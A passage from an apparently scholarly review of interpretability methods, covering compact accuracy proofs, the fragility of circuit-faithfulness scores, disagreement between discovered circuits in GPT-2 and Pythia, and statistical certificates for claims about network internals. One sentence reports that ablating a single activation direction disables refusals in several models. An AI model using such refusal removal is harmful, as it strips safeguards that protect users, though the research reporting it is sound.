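4. Count the questions for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

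If the lead is 10 and the real network could reduce it by at most 7, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by as much as 12, the verifier doesn't count the question, even though the network may answer it correctly.

Under the ρ-set account, the second step takes very little computation. The ideal network treats all questions alike, so its lead is always the same and one run is enough to find it. With the three books, the lead is 2 for all 36 questions.

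### The trial on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to multiply permutations of five objects. Running every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed that all of them were perfectly accurate. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds. The minimum accuracy it guaranteed was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for most of the others, averaging 50.4% across all 100. The coset verifier guaranteed a minimum of 0% for every network. The trial did not include a verifier for the matrix account, which does not specify what ReLU does.

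The ρ-set verifier's failures showed that the account, which its own authors believed, was incomplete for nearly half the networks, although all of those networks gave the right answers. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found 45 that departed from the account, either because the units did not all use the same line or because some pairs of points were missing. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for almost all of the overall average.

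The coset verifier's 0% bounds show only that the coset pattern alone was not enough for this proof, since all the networks Wu and colleagues examined had the pattern. Many choices of input values give a total of zero in the right cases, but some also give totals close to zero in the wrong cases, which would make the network fail. The coset account doesn't specify which values the network uses, so the verifier had to allow for those that would make it fail.

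Technical choices may also have contributed to the 0% bounds. The coset account does not mention the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each answer's score. These amounts were large and would have counted as error, so Wu and colleagues trained networks without a bias for the coset test. But the same amounts ended up in the networks' other weights, which may be why the bounds stayed at 0%. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. A better proof might get a useful bound from the coset account, but it would probably have to add details that Stander and colleagues did not give.

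### When two explanations pass

A high bound is better evidence than correct answers alone, because the verifier has to show that the real network's scores stay close to those of an ideal network that follows the proposed procedure. But the ideal network may have more than one correct description. The ρ-set procedure could be described as comparing the places of objects, or as measuring how far a matrix is from the identity matrix. Both descriptions lead to the same ideal network and the same bound, so the test can't distinguish between them.

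Two explanations could also lead to different proofs that both succeed. If one proof guarantees 90% accuracy and takes one second to check, and another guarantees 99% but takes two seconds, neither is better on both accuracy and time. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs promising because they assess accuracy and simplicity together, but they also say that interpretability lacks an agreed measure of simplicity. Jaburi also co-wrote the ρ-set study.

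### Larger networks

Worst-case assumptions weaken the bound more as a network gets larger. Gross and colleagues found that small errors in approximating several matrices could, in the worst case, combine into an error far larger than the real one and make the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, even a correct account of a large network's procedure could fail this test.

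Researchers have also had to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a separate network that reconstructs activations in many layers from one shared list of features. A proof is easier if one feature dominates each unit's input, because effects that depend on several features at once add to the error. In a small language model that writes stories, penalizing such effects during the crosscoder's training raised the dominant feature's average share from 30% to 80%, but also raised the reconstruction error by about 20%. The resulting bounds were informative within a single multilayer perceptron but still useless for the whole model.

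In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights. The estimate doesn't need a guarantee, but it should be at least as good as one from testing random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC met this standard for a network with 10 weights that finds the smaller of two numbers, correctly estimating that it makes about one error in 13,000. For a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, ARC worked out what several units compute but could not turn this into an estimate as good as random testing.

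## How far do circuits in language models depend on the analyst's choices?

Researchers cannot yet write useful proofs about whole language models, so they usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and scoring what is left. There are many reasonable ways to do this, and the choice can change which circuit scores best. Much of the evidence comes from the name-completion task, in which a model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

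### The name-completion circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, performs this task. The model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. They proposed a procedure with three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Their circuit assigns the work to different heads:

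1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and record its position.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up this record and steer the next group away from "John".
3. The last group, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that lower the score of the correct name. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The gap between the two names' scores was then 87% of the full model's.

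They also found that disabling all the name movers shrank the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then ran a harder test of whether the circuit and the full model stayed similar after losing the same heads. The circuit did well when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model differing by up to 87% of the original gap, so the circuit is incomplete.

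Some of the evidence for the procedure doesn't depend on the exact list of heads. If the model discards repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should lead to more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

### What the analyst has to choose

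Anyone repeating this test has to decide whether to cut whole components (nodes) or single connections between them (edges), what to put in place of the missing activations, how to score the result and how large the circuit may be. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, extended earlier work by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda to a wider range of these choices and found that a circuit's score is highly sensitive to them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then rescored the name-completion circuit in several ways:

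| Choice | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Cut edges instead of nodes | Higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only when cutting nodes |
| Ignore which word positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when computing replacements | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Higher |

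The last choice, whether to compare totals or average the percentages for each sentence, can change the circuit's score. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 points in one sentence and by 1 point in another, while the circuit favours it by 2 points in both. Comparing the totals gives 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

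Miller and colleagues were most concerned about the test that cuts edges and distinguishes between word positions, because it matches the original hypothesis most closely. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit and the model could behave differently in many cases even if the average score was good.

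Some of these choices affect which circuit counts as correct, as well as how well a circuit scores. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Replacing that edge's signal with the one from another text of the same length changes nothing, so the edge is left out of the circuit. It is included if the signal is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the information. An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods against the circuit defined by using zeros, although the methods themselves used signals from other texts, and all three seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both the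 methods and the correct circuit, all three methods found that circuit.

Both circuits are correct here, and nobody disagrees about the program. The larger one includes everything the network needs to run, and the smaller one includes only what varies between inputs. The name-completion task has the same ambiguity. Replacing activations with their averages preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests how the model chooses between names. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too.

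### 15,840 ways to look for one circuit

Miller and colleagues mostly changed one choice at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale varied several choices together to find out whether two competent analysts would make compatible claims about GPT-2 small, for instance in the documentation that regulators require. He varied the search objective, the replacement method, the altered sentences that supplied replacements, the score, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and he fixed the plan before running the main experiment.

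One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about where it mostly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it was spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). This allows nine possible claims. The rate of disagreement is the chance that two different combinations give different claims:

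disagreement = 1 − (the sum over claims c of n_c(n_c − 1)) ÷ (N(N − 1)),

where n_c is the number of combinations that give claim c and N is 7,561. If all nine claims were equally common, the rate would be about 89%. Mahale found 73.2%.

The most common claim (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour is distributed and mostly in early layers. The next (28.5%) was that it is sparse and mostly in late layers. The choice of score mattered most, but the average disagreement among analysts who used the same score was still 59.4%, so agreeing on one choice would not have solved the problem. The random sample of prompts hardly mattered.

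Circuit size, the number of edges kept under the threshold, mattered far more than any of the seven choices. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges gave the early-layer claim, while about three quarters of the circuits in the sparse class gave a late-layer claim. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges and left size out of the claim, disagreement fell to 27.1%. This average is low partly because the largest circuits never disagreed. When the claim included the size class, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed at each fixed size from 10 to 2,000 edges.

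The early-layer and late-layer claims, which Mahale regards as contradictory, conflict about where most of the circuit lies, but both are compatible with the three-step procedure. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the name movers are near the end of the model and depend on heads in earlier layers. A search that keeps only ten edges may find little more than the last step, whereas one that keeps 10,000 will include many of the earlier components that step depends on.

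### Are the circuits better than random ones?

Random circuits with the same mix of sizes led to different claims in 67.7% of pairs. This was less often than for the circuits that the search methods found, but for a reason unrelated to how the model works. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 of the model's attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, so all random circuits of that size lead to the same claim.

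When circuit size was held fixed and left out of the claim, 38.2% of pairs of random circuits disagreed, compared with 27.1% of pairs of discovered circuits. The discovered circuits' mean overlap, measured as shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit, was 14%, about 45 times what would be expected from random circuits of the median size, although the median overlap was only 4%. The search methods therefore find something about the model, but not enough to make analysts agree.

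These figures cover one task and one small model from 2019. Mahale had planned to repeat the work on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so. The accepted circuits were also an uneven sample, because about half came from a single score that rejected almost none of its circuits, while another score rejected 78%.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, the model had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" it should give "D". They used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and one mixed set as a control. They searched for a circuit three times for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

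In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently bigger, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. To test whether each band had its own mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. Edges specific to rare words should have helped with rare words and not with common ones, but the improvement on other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the improvement on the band the edges came from.

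Repeating the search gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches for the same band, but the circuits were about equally accurate on one another's test data. Interchange interventions were consistent with this. In the four larger models, moving activations from a run on one band into a run on another gave the predicted word at least 94% of the time.

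A method that always returned "same mechanism" would also produce these results, so the researchers built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. They then disabled groups of components to check that copying and recall used different parts of the network. In all six networks that passed this check, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The transfer test can therefore detect a difference in mechanism, at least when it is this large.

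Even so, the experiments don't show how much redundancy the models contain. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three explanations: the search gives unstable results, several small circuits can each reproduce the behaviour, or the model has several independent pathways. Their evidence directly supports the first two but is only consistent with the third. Their search also kept or removed each edge at all word positions at once, so it could have missed bands that use the same edge at different positions.

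The results also bear on how to combine circuits. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graph of a model's computation with nine pairs of thresholds, and the resulting circuits overlapped by about a third on average. He proposes keeping only the edges that survive every setting. This removes edges that depend on one arbitrary threshold, but it would also discard interchangeable routes. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while the edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it.

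### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale anticipated the objection that his circuits might be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. He checked which sentences each circuit got right and found that pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of them. Chance agreement, given how often the circuits were right overall, would be about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore close to zero:

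κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.603 − 0.597) ÷ (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015.

He concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, but many of them barely performed the task. A third of the accepted circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size chose the right name out of two about 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Two circuits that both perform at chance will not agree beyond chance, whatever procedure the full model uses. In the other study, nearly every circuit kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy.

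Mahale's larger circuits are a better test because they performed the task well. Accuracy rose with circuit size to 95%, while kappa stayed below 0.05, meaning that the circuits' few mistakes fell on different sentences. This is weak evidence that the circuits use different procedures, because removing different edges from one mechanism could also cause different mistakes.

The other study might have looked much the same by this measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But the average accuracies of those circuits ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits that are each 88% accurate and make unrelated mistakes would agree on

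0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79%

of examples, and at 96% accuracy the figure is about 92%. The reported agreement is therefore close to what unrelated mistakes would produce. The case for a shared mechanism has to rest on the transfer tests and the interchange interventions, which Mahale did not run.

The studies also differed in what they varied. In their main experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method, threshold and replacement method fixed for each model. Mahale changed the methods and checked whether the resulting claims matched. One careful method may find many circuits for a single mechanism, and different methods may still lead analysts to incompatible claims about location.

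### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that settling such disagreements by choosing the circuit with the highest faithfulness score can select the wrong circuit. They compared circuits of equal size using this score and a behavioural test. The score measured how closely a circuit's probabilities for all possible outputs matched the full model's. The behavioural test usually measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, and always used replacement activations from other prompts.

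They ran four automatic search methods on four tasks, including name completion. Even when the score used replacements from other prompts, as the behavioural test did, it ranked the circuit with worse behaviour higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because a circuit can match the probabilities well overall and still get a close decision wrong.

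The type of replacement had a larger effect. Geng and colleagues made equal-sized variants of the published name-completion circuit by swapping some of its 963 edges for others, then compared the variants with one another:

| Replacement used by the score | Pairs in which the score preferred the worse circuit | Average loss in matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 6.1% | 2.8 points |
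| Averages | 24.7% | 6.3 points |
| Zeros | 19.5% | 15.0 points |

The circuits and the behavioural test were the same in every row, so the replacement method alone changed the preference. The proposed explanation is context distortion. Parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from parts outside it, so replacing those signals gives the circuit unfamiliar inputs. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it is worse at reproducing the model's answers.

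To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that the score consistently ranked the wrong way round. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the original signals outside them. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both the prompts used to find it and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of signals was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings. It would be stronger if the same search were also run on correctly ranked pairs, because up to 50 attempts per pair might reverse some of those rankings too. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. The behavioural test replaces signals as well, so it is not a neutral measure of which circuit the intact model uses.

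### Redundancy, measurement and procedure

Measurement seems to account for most of the disagreement that Mahale found, though no experiment has determined exactly how much of the variation between circuits comes from each source. Holding circuit size fixed and leaving it out of the claim reduced the disagreement rate from 73% to 27%, so nearly two thirds of the disagreement depended on how many edges an analyst kept. Measurement must also explain part of the remaining 27%, since the score and the replacement method still varied.

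The network itself is also redundant, though the extent is harder to judge. The backup heads are one example, and Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give another in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs name completion with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both choose the right name every time. The task, replacement method and accuracy are the same and the sizes are similar, so differences in measurement can't explain the low overlap.

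Finding two circuits doesn't show that the intact model runs both side by side. Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. The second circuit works when the rest of the model is switched off, but what remains of it after the removal can't do the task with the rest of the model active. Choosing edges by optimisation also resembles training, so the search may assemble a circuit that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

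These experiments provide much less evidence of disagreement about procedure, partly because few of them looked for it. None of Mahale's nine claims describes how the model chooses a name. Bayat Makou and colleagues did test for different mechanisms, mostly on a copying task, and found no reliable sign of them. The best candidate for a real disagreement is another circuit that Chen and colleagues found for name completion, which has only three edges. A three-edge path from input to output passes through at most two components, so Wang and colleagues' three steps could not each have their own head. If that circuit does the task, it probably uses a different procedure.

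Repeating Wang and colleagues' behavioural test on each rival circuit would help to show whether the circuits differ in procedure or only in location. A circuit that discards repeated names should start to fail when the prompt mentions "Mary" twice, wherever its edges are, so a circuit that keeps succeeding would need a different explanation.

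## What can a finite experiment establish about a procedure?

An experimenter who adds a second "Mary" to the prompt can test each circuit on only a finite number of sentences, so any difference between the results might be due to chance. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He and colleagues worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a network's internals, and which claims no number of trials can establish.

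### The nearest network that would make the claim false

He and colleagues use "mechanism" for the full rule by which a system's state produces its next state. A mechanism is far more detailed than a procedure, since many mechanisms can carry out the same procedure. A claim states that some quantity determined by the mechanism exceeds a threshold, for instance that a set of attention heads carries a model's answer on more than 90% of prompts. A certificate is a rule for when an experimenter may stop experimenting and assert the claim. Whatever the mechanism, the rule must keep the probability of asserting a false claim at or below a chosen level, α.

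To establish the claim, the experimenter has to rule out every mechanism that would make it false. The hardest to rule out is the one whose results look most like the actual network's. D* is the average information per trial that separates the two, if the experimenter divides the trials among the available interventions in the best way:

D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ).

Here wₐ is the fraction of trials that use intervention a, Pₐ is the probability distribution over its outcomes in the actual network, and P′ₐ is the corresponding distribution under θ′, a mechanism that makes the claim false. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Pₐ/P′ₐ) over outcomes drawn from Pₐ.

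Suppose the heads carry the answer on 94% of prompts. The closest way for the claim to be false is a rate of exactly 90%. A success slightly favours 94% and a failure favours 90%, so on average one trial gives

D* = 0.94 ln(0.94 ÷ 0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.01.

He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) ÷ D*

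trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is 3.0 ÷ 0.01, or about 300 trials. With only 100 trials, no certificate can establish the claim more than 57% of the time. As α gets smaller, an experimenter can get close to the minimum without knowing anything about the mechanism beforehand, by choosing each intervention in light of the results so far.

If D* is zero, some mechanism that makes the claim false gives results identical to the actual network's, or as close to identical as one likes. Then, however many trials are run, an experimenter using a certificate will assert the claim with probability at most α, even if it is true.

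### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

He and colleagues built a pair of networks for which this happens. Each has four units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, every unit turns on if an odd number of the other three are on. In the feed-forward chain, the first unit turns on at random and each later unit copies the one before it. All the units that respond to others sometimes end up in the wrong state. The input is the starting state of unit 1, and the output is the state, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain.

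In the chain, the input is copied twice to reach the output. In the recurrent network, units 2, 3 and 4 each combine the input with the starting states of two other units. When unit 1 combines those three results, the starting states of the other units have each entered twice and cancel out, while the input has entered three times and remains. Without errors, the output would equal the input in both networks. He and colleagues set the error rates so that the output matches the input 57.8% of the time in either network, from each of the 16 starting states.

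The networks differ in integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much of a system's control over its own states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has none. D* is therefore zero for the claim that the recurrent network has any integrated information, if the experimenter can only set the input and read the output two steps later.

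Recording a single interior unit is enough to tell the two networks apart. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. Reading the output at a different delay would also separate this pair. But He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it at that delay.

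Internal recordings can also leave D* at zero if they are incomplete. In a similar network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of those units' fidelities. Fidelity runs from 0 for a unit that ignores its inputs to 1 for a perfect one. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore give the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, no matter how long the experimenter records. Setting one of the unrecorded units even once makes the two cases distinguishable. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record or set any unit, so for them this limitation comes from the choice of experiment.

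### Why an obvious truth can be expensive to establish

A claim can hold by a wide margin and still take an enormous number of trials to establish. Computing integrated information means selecting the cut that does the least damage per severed connection, then reporting that cut's total damage. In one network that He and colleagues analysed, a cut through three connections does 0.267 bits of damage and a cut through ten does 0.889 bits. Both do 0.089 bits of damage per connection, so the slightest change in the network determines which cut is selected, and the reported value jumps from one total to the other.

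Just on the high side of that edge, the claim that integrated information exceeds 0.5 bits is true by a margin of 0.39 bits, but it is false for a nearly identical network on the other side. If h is the distance to the edge, D* is about 0.594h², so halving the distance quadruples the minimum number of trials. In simulations, He and colleagues moved the network 64 times closer to the edge, and the margin never fell below 0.389 bits. Moving that much closer raises the minimum number of trials about 4,000-fold.

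The size of a circuit has the same kind of edge, because researchers select the sets of heads that clear a threshold and then report the size of the smallest. Suppose that exactly one set of three heads, and no smaller set, carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts. The claim "at most three heads are enough" is then true, but its cost depends on how far that set is above the threshold. With α = 0.05, the minimum is:

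| Prompts on which the set carries the answer | D* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.017 | 180 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

Every row reports a size of three heads, and the size would be at least four if the set fell short. That difference of at least one head gives no information about the cost.

### Ten training runs

He and colleagues measured circuit size in ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. For name completion, they paired prompts that differed in which name was repeated, and made interchange interventions on sets of heads at the final word position. They counted a set as large enough if, after the intervention, the model preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

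All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was enough in two of them, four needed exactly two heads, and three needed exactly three. In the remaining model, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. Circuit size also changed within a run. In the most closely tracked run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

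Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts and check whether the estimate is above a threshold. This is unreliable when the true rate is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a circuit that works on 89.5% of all prompts will still work on more than 90 of 100 randomly chosen ones over a third of the time. In GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims 38% of the time when the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. Estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time. The certificate that He and colleagues developed supported none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

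### Audits of larger models

Nobody could check the answers against a complete table of results in models with up to 7.6 billion weights, so He and colleagues searched seven such models for promising sets of heads and tested these sets in a pilot. They then registered 224 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", each with a predicted cost, before running certificates on fresh prompts. The tasks were name completion, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions.

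They ran certificates for 223 of the claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted for 89% of them. The success rate is high partly because they registered a claim only if its best set had cleared the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points in the pilot. These results are good evidence that researchers can plan and complete such audits, but they don't show how often published claims about circuits are true.

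Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes far more interventions than showing that one set is, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. In the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, it took 100 interventions to certify that three heads were enough for recalling capitals, and about 114,000 to certify that no pair was. The smallest sufficient set therefore has exactly three heads. A larger model from the same family, with 1.5 billion weights, needs exactly two heads for the same task. Both models are at least 99.9% accurate.

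### From sufficient heads to a procedure

All 220 certified claims concern which components are enough to carry an answer, and are much weaker than claims about how the model arrives at it. The interventions changed heads only at the final word position, when earlier layers may already have done most of the computation. If those heads only copy a name that other components have chosen, swapping their outputs will transfer the other prompt's answer however the name was chosen. A model that discards any name occurring twice could therefore pass the same test as one that identifies the giver and names the other person. Conversely, the two Qwen models may recall capitals by the same steps even though one spreads the last step over an extra head.

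He and colleagues also certified a claim about safety training. In five models, removing a single direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests, and 120 to 200 trials were enough to establish this. The result is relevant to how easily an attacker could disable refusals, but it leaves open how the models recognise a harmful request.

A certificate could in principle cover a procedure, because it needs only a series of successes and failures. The claim might be, for example, that column addition has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 95% in some network. But D* is undefined until someone specifies which networks would make the claim false. If the experimenter may use any one-to-one alignment map, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues almost every network that adds correctly also matches column addition. Only networks that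 give wrong answers would make the claim false, and the experimenter could rule those out by testing behaviour alone.

### Precise scores and rival explanations

More trials make a score more precise, but several explanations can have precise, high scores. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested five name-completion circuits in GPT-2 small, with between 3 and 13 heads each. Restoring any one circuit's original activations during a run on an altered prompt recovered 96% or 97% of the model's original preference for the right name. For each circuit, between 102 and 118 trials were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. Narrower error bars would not show which of the five is the whole mechanism, and Asiaee says that the method solves estimation but leaves identification open.

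The score also depends on which interventions the experiment uses. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer. The two networks agreed 98% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of receiving a value from another image, and 56% of the time when the chance was 50%.

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) distinguishes validation, which measures what changed after an intervention, from identification, which requires a reason why that change supports one mechanism and not another. The distinction matters even when testing whether two heads hold the carry in column addition. If they do, inserting their activations from 21 + 35, which has no carry, into a run on 27 + 35 should lower the answer from 62 to 52.

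But suppose the network uses parallel paths for the last digit and the size, as Claude did for 36 + 59, and the two heads hold the size. The inserted size is about 56 and the last digit is still 2, so the result is 52, the nearest number ending in 2. Column addition predicts the same result. If the two accounts made the same prediction for every donor, both would have an IIA of 100%, and D* would be zero for the claim that the network uses column addition. A donor such as 41 + 35 distinguishes them. It has no carry either, so column addition still predicts 52, but its size is about 76, so the parallel paths should give 72.

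### Which kind of claim does the evidence support?

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models into three levels. The lowest concerns associations. If activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is readable from that layer. The next concerns interventions. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. The highest concerns what would have happened in a particular case, such as what change would have led the model to refuse a prompt that it answered.

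Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about neural networks when they consider claims at the highest level largely unverifiable without further supervision or assumptions. An experimenter can rerun a prompt with the same weights and change one activation, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed. When researchers disable the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads take over, so whether the name movers were necessary for an answer depends on whether the researchers let the backups change.

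None of the three levels guarantees that an explanation is unique, since changing a different set of heads might have changed the answer just as well. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the exact quantity they measure, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class, which is the set of all explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

### How often do papers name their assumptions?

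Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions needed for identification, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a high score to support a causal claim without separately explaining why the score supports it, and three more did this in part. The two papers that did not do this were about the failures of such tests.

A larger audit of 30 papers adds less evidence than its size suggests. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section either, but the coders read only abstracts and basic publication details, where no such section could appear. The coders judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and don't present the figures as estimates for the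 whole field.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording was stronger than the method supports. Language models annotated the claims, and people checked some of the annotations. The result depends on reading words such as "encodes" as claims at the highest level, when many authors mean only that a quantity can be read from the activations. Discounting the cases that rest on such conventions lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording and that the underlying findings may well be correct.

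When an unstated assumption fails, readers can't easily tell which conclusions depended on it. For example, researchers use sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features, and some have treated these features as the model's basic units. Lin and Liu point to later work in which about a third of the features from a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This cast doubt on earlier conclusions that required the features to be basic units, but the papers had not stated that requirement.

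### What a high score has to assume

Lin and Liu list assumptions for each common method. For a claim that a network uses one procedure, their lists and the cases above suggest that an author should state at least the following:

- Which rival procedures the author considered, at what level of detail, and when two of them count as the same.
- Which alignment maps the search could use, and why a good match reflects the network and not the flexibility of the map.
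- Which inputs, donors and replacement values produced the score, and where the rivals predict different outputs under those interventions.
- Why the intervention should not open a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs, and why parts outside the description are not doing the same job or compensating for the change.
- Why the chosen measure of output reflects the behaviour in question. A larger gap between the scores of two names, for example, doesn't guarantee that the model would give either name as its answer.

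An author can test some of these directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running a method on versions of the network with random weights to check whether it finds structure in anything. In one such experiment, small classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of the language model BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies. This comparison can expose a test that almost any network would pass, but two rival procedures may both fit the trained network far better than the random ones. To choose between them, the author needs an intervention for which the two procedures would give different results.

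Lin and Liu ask authors to give, for each main assumption, a test, an analysis of what follows if it is wrong, or a finding that would count against it. They accept that this could become boilerplate, and a list of assumptions that don't affect the conclusion would be useless. In the addition example, the assumption about rival explanations does affect what the author may claim. Someone who has tried only donors like 21 + 35 can report that the two heads hold either a carry or an estimate of the answer's size, but would need to try a donor like 41 + 35 before calling the procedure column addition.

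## Which evaluation claims survive when several procedures fit?

An experimenter who has tried only donors like 21 + 35 can't yet say what the two attention heads hold, but can still say that they affect the answer. The experimenter can test any other claim by checking it against every admissible description. A claim is determinate if it is true under all of them or false under all of them. If it is true under some and false under others, the evidence so far supports neither asserting nor denying it.

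### Checking claims against M and M*

Suppose a device judges whether two pairs of symbols show the same relation, and the only agreed test of a description of the device is whether it gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. Procedure M, which compares the symbols within each pair and then compares the results, passes this test. So does procedure M*, which compares the symbols in the first pair but looks up the final answer in a table.

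- "It answers correctly on all 16 inputs" is true under both descriptions.
- "It checks whether the second pair match" is true under M and false under M*.
- "It will succeed on new symbols" is neither true nor false under either description.

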